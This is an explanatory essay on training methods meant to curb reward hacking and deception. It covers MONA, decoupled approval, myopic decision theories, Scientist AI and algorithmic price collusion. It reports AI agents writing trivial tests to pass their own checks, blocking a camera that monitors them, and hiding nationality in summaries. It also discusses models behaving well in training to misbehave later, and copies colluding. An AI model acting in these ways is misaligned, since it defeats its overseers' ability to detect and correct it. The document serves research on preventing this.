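Järviniemi and colleagues suspected that Mythos 5 attacked an outside project because training had rewarded it for finishing tasks, regardless of how it did so. One response is to reward each step by how good it looks to an overseer instead of rewarding final results, much as Christiano's approval-directed agent would choose its actions. In experiments on small tasks, this prevented most of the cheating, and the agents often performed well. However, in some of the best results, the overseer's judgement came from a program that had already solved the task.

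### Keeping later rewards out of earlier steps

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed the best-known method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (*MONA*, 2025). It aims to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that combines at least two steps.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent in situation s to choose the action a that maximises

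r(s, a) + V(s′),

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the situation that follows, and V is the total reward the agent can expect from there on. Through V, a reward at the end of a task strengthens the actions that led to it. MONA removes V and has the agent maximise

r(s, a) + A(s, a),

where A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without observing what the action leads to. In practice, the researchers cut each recorded attempt into single steps and train on each step as if it were a whole task. The agent can still learn to do things that pay off later, but only if the overseer expects them to.

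### Writing the tests and then the code

In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote a program to solve it. A separate copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but was not told to check how much of the problem they covered. The program's score was the share of those tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The model could therefore cheat by writing tests that were correct but trivial. The task imitates situations where people rely on an AI system for some of the evidence about its own work.

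Suppose thorough tests score 0.9 and trivial ones 0.8, and the model's program would pass 60% of the thorough tests but all of the trivial ones. In the experiment, the score for the tests counted a tenth as much as the score for the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the rewards from both steps, so thorough tests earn 0.09 + 0.6 = 0.69, trivial tests earn 0.08 + 1 = 1.08, and the model learns to write trivial tests. MONA compares only 0.9 with 0.8 at the first step, so it rewards thorough tests more.

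Models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning got high training scores, but their programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. For example, a model might test only that an empty list gives zero, then write a program that always returns zero. Models trained with MONA got lower training scores but did better on the separate tests. Each method had ten training runs, scored in the same way.

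Here, training without outcomes improved the model's real ability, because the outcome was a poor measure of success. But to leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. The experiment therefore does not show that MONA could make a good coding agent better.

In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) asked why MONA did not also produce trivial tests, since a trivial test can be correct. Lindner, who helped develop the method, thought the scoring model rated comprehensive tests slightly higher, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. MONA therefore works best when the overseer rates the first step of a cheat at least slightly lower than an honest step. If the overseer rates them equally, the result depends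 on the model's existing tendencies.

MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. A program can pass its tests by listing the expected answer to each one, which the researchers discouraged with the penalty for length.

### Blocking the camera

Another experiment used a four-by-four grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns one point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. The designers want only one box in the hole, so the camera ends the attempt when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes into the hole and earn two points.

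The researchers computed a policy that did the task as intended and used its value estimates as the overseer's ratings. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final results from the original team's released data. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated in 91.5% of attempts and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The agent trained with MONA never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9% of attempts.

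Farquhar and colleagues then added random errors to the overseer's ratings. The larger the errors, the less consistently the agent completed the task. Training it on rewards from several steps at once made up for some of the lost foresight, but using too many steps brought the cheating back. Even with large errors, they found a number of steps at which the agent did well without cheating. With no ratings at all, an agent trained only on the immediate reward for each step did not learn the task, because most steps towards the hole earn no reward.

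Heath replaced the ideal overseer with simple models that had learned from examples to recognise intended behaviour and cheating. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. The experiment is weak evidence about learned overseers, partly because the agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once.

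### Ratings that depend on results

In a third experiment, a language model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each applicant using only its summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while comparing income with expenses gave the right answer 70% of the time. Each right answer scored 1 point and each wrong answer scored −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

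The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher because it learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. For example, it described the same finances more critically when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh.

The researchers then changed how they rated MONA's summaries. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, which decided on the loan, and rated the summary by whether that decision was right. The model began hiding the nationality in its summaries again. Each step was still trained only on its own rating, but that rating now depended on the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a very good forecaster could have the same effect. If the overseer based ratings on a prediction market, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would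 unknowingly reward the cheat.

An overseer who judges a step by imagining where it leads might make a similar mistake. Filan described an example from the AI researcher Richard Ngo in which an AI system writes the first paragraph of a book. The overseer imagines a finished book that sells well and approves the paragraph, but fails to notice that the book would be propaganda for AI. Lindner agreed that such a policy could earn the highest ratings under MONA, but thought training was unlikely to find it, because the opening steps would have to earn good ratings before the agent had learned the rest of the plan, and most such steps would look strange. Filan thought the danger was greatest when an overseer could tell that a plan would succeed but not how, for instance because the system had handed the work to a company or another program.

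### How much better than its overseer can an agent become?

An agent trained with MONA can do better than its overseer would alone. Suppose a chess player wins 60% of games after one move and 70% after another, but habitually plays the first. If the player rates the moves by these chances, an agent trained on the ratings will play the second. Farquhar and colleagues prove that when ratings measure how well an expert would do after taking over from the agent, a perfectly trained MONA agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. If the ratings instead measure how well the best possible policy would do, the agent's policy is also the best possible, but anyone who could supply such ratings would already know how to do the task.

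MONA works less well when a good action looks bad to the overseer. When DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move in the second game baffled top players before they recognised it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would struggle to teach such a move. Filan was less sure, because commentators at the time found the move unusual but took it seriously. Some other surprising moves by Go programs make sense to people once they see the next ten or so moves. Filan suggested training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgements and measuring how far it surpassed the amateur.

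Lindner expected that MONA could produce systems well above human level, because judging an idea is often easier than having it. Researchers regularly recognise excellent proposals they would not have thought of themselves. But Lindner also said the team had hoped for more realistic demonstrations and had not achieved them. The language models in the study completed only two steps per task. The experiments therefore do not show how much less capable MONA would make a system on a project of hundreds of steps, where an overseer's small misjudgements could add up.

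### Rating an action the agent did not take

An earlier method, decoupled approval, deals with actions that change their own ratings. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), an agent draws two actions independently from its policy at each step. It carries out one, asks the overseer to rate the other, and learns only from that rating.

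Suppose pressing a button adds 100 to the next rating. An agent that receives ratings for what it does will learn to press the button. With decoupled approval, the extra 100 goes to whichever action the agent happened to ask about, so on average it does not favour any action. The method works only if tampering changes every rating by the same amount. A button that raised the ratings of some actions more than others could still teach the agent to prefer those actions.

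Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated three-dimensional world where agents collected apples. The world stored each rating as the distance between two blocks that the agent could move.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
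| True rewards that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with decoupled approval scored 93% as high as the one trained on protected rewards, but its ratings came from a neural network that had learned from those rewards. The ratings in the camera experiment also came from a policy that had been optimised for the intended outcome. These experiments show that good ratings can pass on ability that outcome-based training produced elsewhere, but not that people could give equally good ratings for a task nobody has solved.

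### Can a one-step training signal produce a planner?

Training that rewards one step at a time can still produce a network that plans internally. The policy network of the chess engine Leela learned to look ahead even though it was trained on one position at a time, and an overseer who rewards farsighted actions may also lead a network to plan.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA removes an incentive for multi-step cheating but cannot guarantee that the agent will not cheat. An agent might take the first step of a cheat because that step happens to earn a good rating. It might also keep a disposition to cheat from earlier training, which MONA would not penalise as long as the agent's individual steps looked good. MONA therefore makes training less likely to teach an agent to plan for later rewards, but does not rule this out.

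### Many services instead of one agent

Eric Drexler (not the Drexler who led the study of planning policies) proposed limiting the tasks themselves. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he describes advanced AI as a collection of services that each deliver a particular result with limited time and resources. One service might design a bridge, another might look for weaknesses in the design, and people would decide whether to build it. Developing new services would also be a service, so the collection could learn to do new kinds of work without one agent responsible for everything.

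This proposal allows outcome-based training and search. The bridge designer could compare thousands of designs and learn from simulations of how well they hold up. It would stop once it delivered a design, and nothing in its task would depend on whether anyone built the bridge. Drexler's services could therefore use the kind of search that hard problems seem to need without having a goal that lasts from one task to the next.

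The difficulty is coordination. If tests show that a bridge would cost too much, someone or something has to decide whether to change the design, the materials or the location. People could make these decisions, but the project would then move at their speed. A coordinating AI system would be faster, but it would have to deal with unexpected obstacles over a long period, which is the kind of work Soares associates with wanting things. Drexler's proposal would still limit that system to one project, so it is a more convincing account of capable AI without permanent goals than of capable AI without any goals.

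### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. The paper divides agency into goal-directedness, intelligence, and the ability to act in the world. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals and very little ability to act. It would estimate probabilities, help with scientific research, and check the actions of less trustworthy AI systems.

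*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) specifies the design in more detail. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and its developers never adjust it or choose between versions based on the effects of its answers. For example, it could predict that publishing a forecast would start a bank run, but training would not reward it for starting or preventing one. The developers would not reward it for pleasing users either, which distinguishes the design from MONA.

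The data would also distinguish claims from facts, so that the predictor does not simply imitate what people write. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company states that its product is safe. The data record only that the company said this, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether it is true.

One objection, which sceptics also raised about Arthur, is that strong prediction brings agency back through internal search. The Scientist AI does have a component that resembles search, which proposes explanations for the predictor to evaluate, but its purpose is to answer the current question accurately.

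Bengio and colleagues do not claim that a harmful internal search is impossible. They argue that it could cause the kinds of harm they consider only by giving wrong answers that fit together, such as underestimating the danger of every step in a harmful plan. They prove that, under their assumptions,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when untrained predictors are grouped by their score on the training objective. C is a limit on how much training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

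The paper gives reasons to expect both numbers to be small but does not measure them. C could be large if gradient descent finds predictors with hidden goals more easily than predictors without them that score equally well. The objection about hidden search therefore depends on the size of C, which experiments might help to estimate.

The design's ability is also untested. Bengio and colleagues describe what the process for separating claims from facts must do but give no finished algorithm for it, and their accuracy guarantees assume enough data and computation. The predictor would also need other software around it to get things done. For example, an AI agent might propose installing a software update, the predictor would estimate the risk of harm, and a fixed rule could block the update if the risk was too high. The whole system would then act towards goals, but people could inspect those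 goals in its code. The proof does not cover the safety of such systems.

### Would developers choose agents anyway?

Even if these designs work, competitors may prefer agents trained on outcomes. One reason, which Shah (2019) explains in *Will humans build goal-directed agents?*, is that pursuing a goal is one of the few known ways for an AI system to find strategies that no person has thought of, such as AlphaGo's 37th move. A company that wants a better battery may not care whether an overseer could have foreseen which experiments would lead to it.

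Farquhar and colleagues reply that a strategy nobody understands may be brilliant or may only exploit a mistake in how people measure success. In Go, the rules define winning exactly, so people can trust the result. In the coding task, the outcome-trained model did better on its own tests but wrote worse programs. Shah's argument is therefore strongest where people can check results reliably. They might be able to do that for a battery, but probably not for advice on running a country.

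In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen argues more broadly that a tool that only gives advice is at a disadvantage because it has to wait for a person to act. A trading firm that uses one will lose to a firm whose program places its own orders. Gwern also argues that agents learn better because they can choose their own data, experiments and calculations. Suppose a system has to find the temperature at which a material fails, out of 1,000 possibilities. It can finish in ten tests if it chooses each one to halve the remaining range, but it will usually need hundreds if the tests are chosen at random.

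Bengio and colleagues answer the point about learning by allowing the system around the predictor to search databases and run programs. Any component that learns to choose these actions should count as successful only when it improves the predictions, not when it changes the world in some other way. Such a component would still choose actions for their expected results, so they accept some internal goal-directed optimisation but restrict what it aims at.

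The reply to the point about speed is similar. A predictor can check an agent's actions automatically, so no person has to approve each one. But the system is then an agent with a safety check, much as Gwern predicted, and a competitor could leave the check out. Farquhar and colleagues accept a version of this problem. They do not recommend MONA for today's systems, because developers can usually still detect and correct cheating in them. They expect the loss of performance to become worth accepting once AI systems can cheat in ways that people cannot detect. Developers would have to recognise that point before they reached it, and those who gave up performance first could lose customers to those who waited.

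## Can a system that judges one act at a time make commitments?

Precommitment means fixing now how one will act later, even if another act looks better when the time comes. Suppose 100 customers each owe £100 to a company that is about to close. Suing a customer would recover the £100 but cost £300 in fees. If the customers know that the company will sue anyone who doesn't pay, even at a loss, they all pay, and it collects £10,000 without suing anybody. If the company instead decides each case by what suing would achieve from then on, it never sues, because each case would lose £200, and customers who know this don't pay.

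An AI system that re-evaluates every act by its consequences cannot bind itself in this way. Designers who wanted a system to collect the debts might therefore build one that chooses a whole policy in advance and sticks to it. The system might also make this change itself. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an online essay about systems that care only about the present step, considers agents that follow causal decision theory, which values an act only by what it causes. Such agents would rewrite themselves to honour some bargains they would otherwise break, because they would do better that way. Another essay, *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, describes this kind of reasoning as something like "cooperating with your past self".

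Choosing a policy by its overall results means considering situations that have not arisen, so the goal behind the choice covers more than one act. Because commitments are valuable, this is a reason to expect competition to favour systems that look beyond the present step.

However, a fixed policy commits a system to future acts without any internal goal. A program with the single rule "sue 30 days after a missed payment" will sue even at a loss, because the rule doesn't depend on what suing costs. Customers who could read the program would therefore pay. Pricing software can similarly commit a shop to matching its rivals' prices.

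Programs can even make commitments that depend on each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes programs that read each other's code before playing once. One, called CliqueBot, cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so it defects against a program that behaves identically but is formatted differently. Another, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate if they can check long enough proofs, and FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. FairBot searches only for a proof and doesn't compare outcomes, so it would do the same if the payoffs changed.

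Somebody chose these rules for their results, as with the bottle cap. A commitment requires a rule that others can predict and the system will not abandon, but the goal behind the rule can be the designer's rather than the system's.

### What a learner misses by comparing acts

Many systems learn their policies by trial and error, and some common methods tend to miss valuable commitments. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learners that store an estimated value for each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. Their environments respond to the learner's policy as well as to its actions.

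One example is a version of Newcomb's problem. An agent can take only a closed box, or both that box and an open one containing 5 points. A predictor that knows the agent's policy has already put 10 points in the closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Whatever the closed box contains, taking both boxes earns 5 points more than taking it alone. But an agent that always takes only the closed box earns 10 points, while one that always takes both earns 5.

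Suppose a learner takes only the closed box 90% of the time, and the predictor fills that box with the same probability. Taking the closed box earns 9 on average and taking both earns 14, so the learner takes both more often. The predictor then fills the closed box less often, and the learner's rewards fall. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action it takes is the best one given that the agent has that policy. The proof assumes that the learner's estimates become accurate and that it eventually almost always takes the action it rates highest. Always taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy here, so the learner can settle only on that policy, which earns 5.

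Driverless cars may face a similar problem. If other drivers know that a type of car always gives way, they cut it off more often. A company could have its cars drive carefully on some days and assertively on others, chosen at random, and compare the results. The comparison would miss the effect of the car's reputation, which is the same on both kinds of day. A commitment to driving assertively might shorten the car's journey times, but a system that learns by comparing single acts would not discover this.

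Ratifiable policies can be good. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows the policy, some of these learners find the best one, which is to play all three moves equally often. Bell and colleagues also expect most real situations to depend only partly on an agent's policy. The result therefore shows that learning act by act can make a system perform worse, but not that it usually performs much worse.

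### The button

So far, judging acts separately has prevented commitments. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a case where agents that care only about their own step behave as if they had made one. On each step, an agent can press a button or leave it alone. Pressing earns 1 point on that step and costs the agent on the next step 10 points. Each agent's score depends on its own choice and its predecessor's:

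| | This agent presses | This agent refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Previous agent pressed** | −9 | −10 |
| **Previous agent refrained** | 1 | 0 |

The designers want the agent to press, because this would show that it ignores later steps. Pressing earns 1 point more in both rows. But suppose the agent on each step is a copy of the one before, and knows it. It can reason that its predecessor probably made the same choice, so it will probably get −9 if it presses and 0 if it refrains. Every copy that reasons like this refrains, although none of them cares about the next one.

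The copies need not be perfect. If the predecessor made the same choice with probability p, the expected score is 1 − 10p for pressing and −10(1 − p) for refraining, so refraining is better whenever p is above 0.55.

People call this reasoning superrationality. It is close to evidential decision theory, which counts what an act reveals about the world as well as what it causes. An agent that counted only what its act causes would press, because nothing it does now can change what its predecessor did.

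This defeats the designers' hope that a system which counts only the present step would never give up something now for the sake of later steps. Deception in training is such a trade, because the system behaves as its developers want, at some cost to its own goal, so that a later version can pursue that goal unchecked. In the button example, refraining represents this trade. The essay suggests that in a real case each copy might gain either a small chance of being deployed or its own existence, since training would have changed the system if earlier copies had misbehaved.

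This is speculative. A system would have to value existing or being used, know about its other copies, and treat its own choice as evidence of theirs. A simpler kind of uncertainty could have the same effect. Suppose pressing takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that does not know which step it is on refrains if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is already past step 1,000, because its expected loss is then more than 1 point. A system that cannot tell whether it is in training or in use might behave well for a similar reason.

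### Cooperating with a past self

Training can also produce this behaviour in systems that do not reason about copies. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) had an agent play a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earned half a point more than cooperating on the present step but reduced the next step's reward by a full point. The agents were trained to count only the present reward, so they should have defected, and with a simple learning method they almost always did.

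Adding population-based training changed the result. This method trains many agents at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. An agent that cooperates now has probably been cooperating for a while, so it is benefiting from its earlier moves. It therefore scores well and gets copied, even if selection is based on only one step's reward.

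Q-learning, a standard method that stores a value for each action, sometimes failed without any such selection. When the agent mostly defects, its defections usually follow defections and earn −0.5, and when it mostly cooperates, its cooperation usually follows cooperation and earns 0. The stored values combine rewards from both situations, so the value of cooperating can be about the same as that of defecting. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. This does not contradict the theorem of Bell and colleagues, because these agents kept choosing at random on a tenth of their moves and never met its conditions.

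Krueger and colleagues also tried moving each agent to a different copy of the game after every step, so that another agent benefited from its cooperation. This nearly eliminated cooperation in most settings, though it still reached 20% in some small populations. The same remedy did not work well in a simulated news service, where the system could improve its predictions by changing its readers' interests.

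These agents were tiny, and the game gave them only two moves. A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* argues that current training usually reinforces individual actions instead of selecting whole policies, and so should teach reward-seeking agents to defect if they practise on similar games. Redwood Research suggests that systems that choose each action only to get that action reinforced may find it harder to collude, because a single action leaves little room to devise and carry out a joint plan. But it considers these arguments fragile and takes little reassurance from them. Whether a system trained to be myopic stays myopic therefore depends on details of the training method as well as on the reward.

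### Do language models reason about copies of themselves?

Language models can follow the copies' reasoning when someone points out the similarity. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. The researchers then told the models how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%, and collected ten answers at each level.

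Six models went from never cooperating at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%, completing the switch somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level and tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker that it could not affect. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of its answers, but went back to defecting at higher levels.

In their written reasoning, the models focused mostly on their own payoff and rarely on what was best for both players. As similarity rose, they increasingly argued that the other player would probably make the same choice as them. The agents in the button example reason the same way. Kundu and colleagues also cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models tended to view evidential decision theory more favourably.

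But some of the cooperation may have been a response to the word "similar". In one condition, the researchers told the models that the score came from comparing random dice rolls or coin tosses, which can't help predict how another player will choose. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognised that such a score was noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when it was 100%. The prompt also described the game explicitly and told the models how similar the players were. The experiment shows that models can reason in the way that would defeat a myopic design, but not that they would think of their other copies unprompted during training.

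### Ignoring one's influence on others

One response is to design an agent that cannot take such considerations into account. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposes Lonely Causal Decision Theory. Because this theory starts from causal decision theory, an agent that follows it already ignores the bargain between copies. The agent also ignores its ordinary influence on other decision-makers, including its own later self.

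Suppose a causal diagram has an arrow from the agent's action to the overseer's decision whether to stop it, and another from that decision to what the agent can do later. An ordinary causal agent takes both arrows into account. An LCDT agent deletes the last arrow on every path from its action to another decision. It replaces that arrow with a fixed expectation of what the decision will be, then chooses the action that looks best in the altered diagram. It keeps all paths that lead to a result without passing through anyone's decision.

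Suppose an agent goes through one step of training and then one step of use, but cannot tell which it is in. If it misbehaves in training, it earns 1 point and the overseer stops it. If it gets through training and misbehaves in use, it earns 4. Always misbehaving earns 1, while misbehaving half the time earns an average of (½ × 1) + (½ × ½ × 4) = 1.5. An agent that looks ahead therefore has a reason to behave well some of the time to get past the overseer. An LCDT agent has deleted the arrow to the overseer, so it thinks nothing it does in training matters. Since misbehaving in use earns points, it always misbehaves, and its developers can catch and correct it in training.

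LCDT severely limits what an agent can do. An LCDT agent cannot make threats or promises, because these work by changing what others decide. It would not even ask a person to open a door. If a person rates the agent's actions, as Hugh does with Arthur, the agent expects the same rating whatever it does, so it has no reason to prefer a good action. A commenter on the essay points out that an agent trained on rewards from a person would be useless for the same reason, though one rewarded by a sensor might still do well.

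The altered diagram can also be inconsistent. If the agent threw away somebody's lunch, it might know the food was gone and still expect the person to eat it at noon. And the agent has to know which parts of the diagram are decisions. If it modelled a person as a collection of mechanisms, it would find no decision to protect and could deceive them as any other agent could.

The essay's main answer is to use LCDT agents to imitate people. An agent that predicts what a person would do and then does the same can succeed without changing anyone's decision. This would keep some of the ability if imitation is enough for the task. Some long-term plans would still be possible, because an agent could start building a factory and expect its later self to finish it.

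### Whose view of commitments does an approval-directed agent follow?

Christiano's approval-directed agent is a less drastic answer, because the overseer can decide which commitments to honour. Oesterheld (2019) shows in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* that this depends on how the overseer computes the score.

In one version of Newcomb's problem, the open box holds $1,000, the closed box may hold $1 million, and the predictor is right 90% of the time. If Hugh waits to see how much money Arthur gets and scores him on that, Arthur's choice depends on his own decision theory. He takes only the closed box if he follows evidential decision theory, and both boxes if he follows causal decision theory.

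Now suppose Hugh never sees the money and scores only the act. If Hugh reasons evidentially, he expects $900,000 from taking only the closed box and $101,000 from taking both, so he scores taking only the closed box higher. If he reasons causally, he scores taking both higher, because it always adds $1,000. Arthur takes whichever act Hugh scores higher, whatever theory Arthur uses. In Christiano's proposal, as in MONA, the overseer rates an act without seeing what it leads to, so the overseer's theory determines which act the agent chooses. Oesterheld notes that scores given without seeing the result are less accurate, which may slow the agent's learning.

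An agent that judges one act at a time can keep a commitment if the standard it uses favours keeping commitments. If Hugh would approve of suing a customer because the company had threatened to, Arthur sues, even at a loss. Arthur doesn't need a goal that lasts from the threat to the lawsuit. But if customers expect Hugh to relent when a case comes up, they won't believe the threat and won't pay.

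Christiano saw less need to settle the theory of decisions about commitments in advance, because an act-based agent defers to people. An agent that followed a mistaken decision theory on its own authority might keep it forever, since many decision theories look right when judged by their own standards.

The strongest reply is that some early mistakes might be too hard to correct afterwards. Christiano mentions the worry that an AI system could give in to blackmail by a distant superintelligence, or meet some other unforeseen problem. He sees some merit in this but thinks people could mishandle such problems about as badly as an act-based system would, so he treats them as separate from the problem of controlling AI.

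That answer is less convincing for ordinary threats that leave no time to consult anyone. Suppose an act-based system runs a hospital's computers and receives a ransom demand with a one-minute deadline. If it predicts that its overseer would pay, it pays, and other criminals learn that the hospital gives in. People could prevent this by giving the system a fixed rule never to pay, which would need no internal goal. But the rule deters criminals only if they believe nobody will override it, whereas Christiano tolerates early mistakes because people can step in and correct them.

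## Can components without goals collude?

Some designs for safe AI, such as Eric Drexler's bounded services, divide work among many limited systems and have some of them check the others. This protects people only if the systems do not collude, that is, coordinate in ways that benefit themselves or their measured scores at the expense of the people they are meant to serve. If collusion required internal goals, a system made of parts without goals would be safe from it.

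Researchers have studied this most closely in pricing software. The comparison is imperfect because pricing software serves sellers, while their customers lose out. But it shows how separate programs can come to coordinate without anyone arranging it.

### Two programs that learn to keep prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market with two sellers, whose products cost 1 per unit to make. Each seller would charge about 1.47 if they competed in a single round, while a monopolist who owned both would charge about 1.92. Each seller used Q-learning, which stores a value for each action, to choose among 15 prices ranging from slightly below 1.47 to slightly above 1.92.

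Each program remembered only the two prices from the previous period. There are 15 × 15 = 225 such pairs, so each program's table held 225 × 15 = 3,375 values, one for each price it could charge after each pair. After every period, the program adjusted one value, using the profit it had just made and the best value stored for the new pair of prices. It chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest stored value. It had no model of its rival and no way to communicate with it.

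Calvano and colleagues scored the programs' profits on a scale from 0% (competitive) to 100% (monopoly). The average score was between 70% and 90% across a wide range of settings. In the setting they examined most closely, it was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

Economists do not usually count high prices alone as collusion. They also look for a pattern of rewards and punishments that makes undercutting unprofitable. To test for this, the researchers waited until the programs had finished learning, then forced one to cut its price for a single period. When both programs had been charging 1.78, the rival responded by cutting its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. Prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut lost money for the program that made it.

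Neither program has to reason about punishment for this to happen. Suppose a seller earns £10 a day while both prices are high. Undercutting earns £15 on the first day, then £5 on each of the next three days while prices recover. That is £30 over four days, compared with £40 for leaving the price alone. A program that has tried both will store a lower value for undercutting, because each value includes the profits that usually follow. The rival cuts its price in response because that action has the highest value in its own table. Like the robot that stored its distance from the food, the programs use numbers that summarise consequences, so they can choose prices without predicting what will follow.

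Memory and patience both mattered. Programs with no memory charged close to the competitive price. When the researchers made the programs give much less weight to later profits, the score fell from 85% to 16%. Making the components myopic therefore prevented most of this kind of collusion.

### Strategy or failure to learn?

Programs can also keep prices high because they never find that a lower price would earn more. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found high prices among programs that had no memory and so could not have punished anyone. *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) calls this spurious collusion and attributes it to how those programs explored. Each started with very high estimates of what every price would earn, tried prices until the estimates fell to realistic levels, and could settle before finding the best price. When programs without memory explored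 at random instead, they charged about 1.07 for a product that cost 1. Patient programs with memory still earned over 80% of monopoly profits, which suggests that their high prices depended on responding to each other.

A newer criticism is harder to answer. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs and saw the same response to a price cut. They then forced one program in each pair to raise its price to the monopoly level, and in 960 pairs the rival cut its price, as it had after being undercut. In 914 pairs, prices returned to the same level or cycle from every possible starting point, so they would have recovered after any disturbance.

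These two findings do not rule out punishment, because a rule could punish every departure from the usual price. Calvano and colleagues had noticed that after a small price cut, both programs cut further before recovering, which would be odd if prices simply drifted back. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the best response to each program's fixed rule. The single-period cut lost money in 92% of pairs, as in the original study, while the best response raised profits by 17.5% on average. In all but one pair, at least one program could have earned more by changing its prices.

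Calvano and colleagues found that, in about half of their simulations, each program was already responding as well as possible to the other. Differences in training and measurement may explain some of the disagreement with the newer result. If the newer result is right, high prices last because the programs never try the price changes that would raise their profits. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) still treats the learned rules as a system of punishments, but presents this as an assumption.

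Both studies found that coordination depended on whether the programs had trained together. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit score fell from 85% to about 20%. As the programs kept learning, it recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did not let their programs learn from new partners, and the amount by which prices exceeded the competitive level fell by 80%.

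It is unclear how much of this would happen in real markets. *Artificial Collusion*, by den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, argues that Q-learning finds collusive strategies too slowly to matter to a firm, and finds them only if competitors commit to the same algorithm. In one typical setting of the original experiment, learning took 850,000 periods, or about eight years at one price change every five minutes. Better algorithms could make collusion more or less likely. Calvano and colleagues cite one type that learned to collude much faster, while *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) mentions evidence that more advanced algorithms outperform Q-learning without colluding.

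### High prices without punishment

A seller can also raise prices by committing to a simple rule. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) show that when firms choose pricing rules that respond to their rivals' prices, those rules can raise prices even if the firms compete without colluding. The model reflects real differences between sellers. In a 2019 draft, Brown and MacKay used hourly prices of over-the-counter drugs to show that five large online retailers had different pricing technology.

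Suppose two shops sell similar products that cost them nothing. Each sells 12 units a day, minus 2 for every pound in its own price, plus 1 for every pound in its rival's price. If they set prices at the same time, both charge £4. Now the second shop installs software that always charges £3 plus a quarter of the first shop's price, which is the most profitable response to that price. The first shop now gains fewer customers from a price cut than before, because the second shop cuts its price too. The first shop's most profitable price is now £4.29, the second shop charges £4.07, and both earn more than they did at £4.

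The software makes the most profitable reply to any price, so it does not punish the first shop. The first shop could find £4.29 by trial and error. Customers pay more because one shop has committed to a rule and the other has adapted to it.

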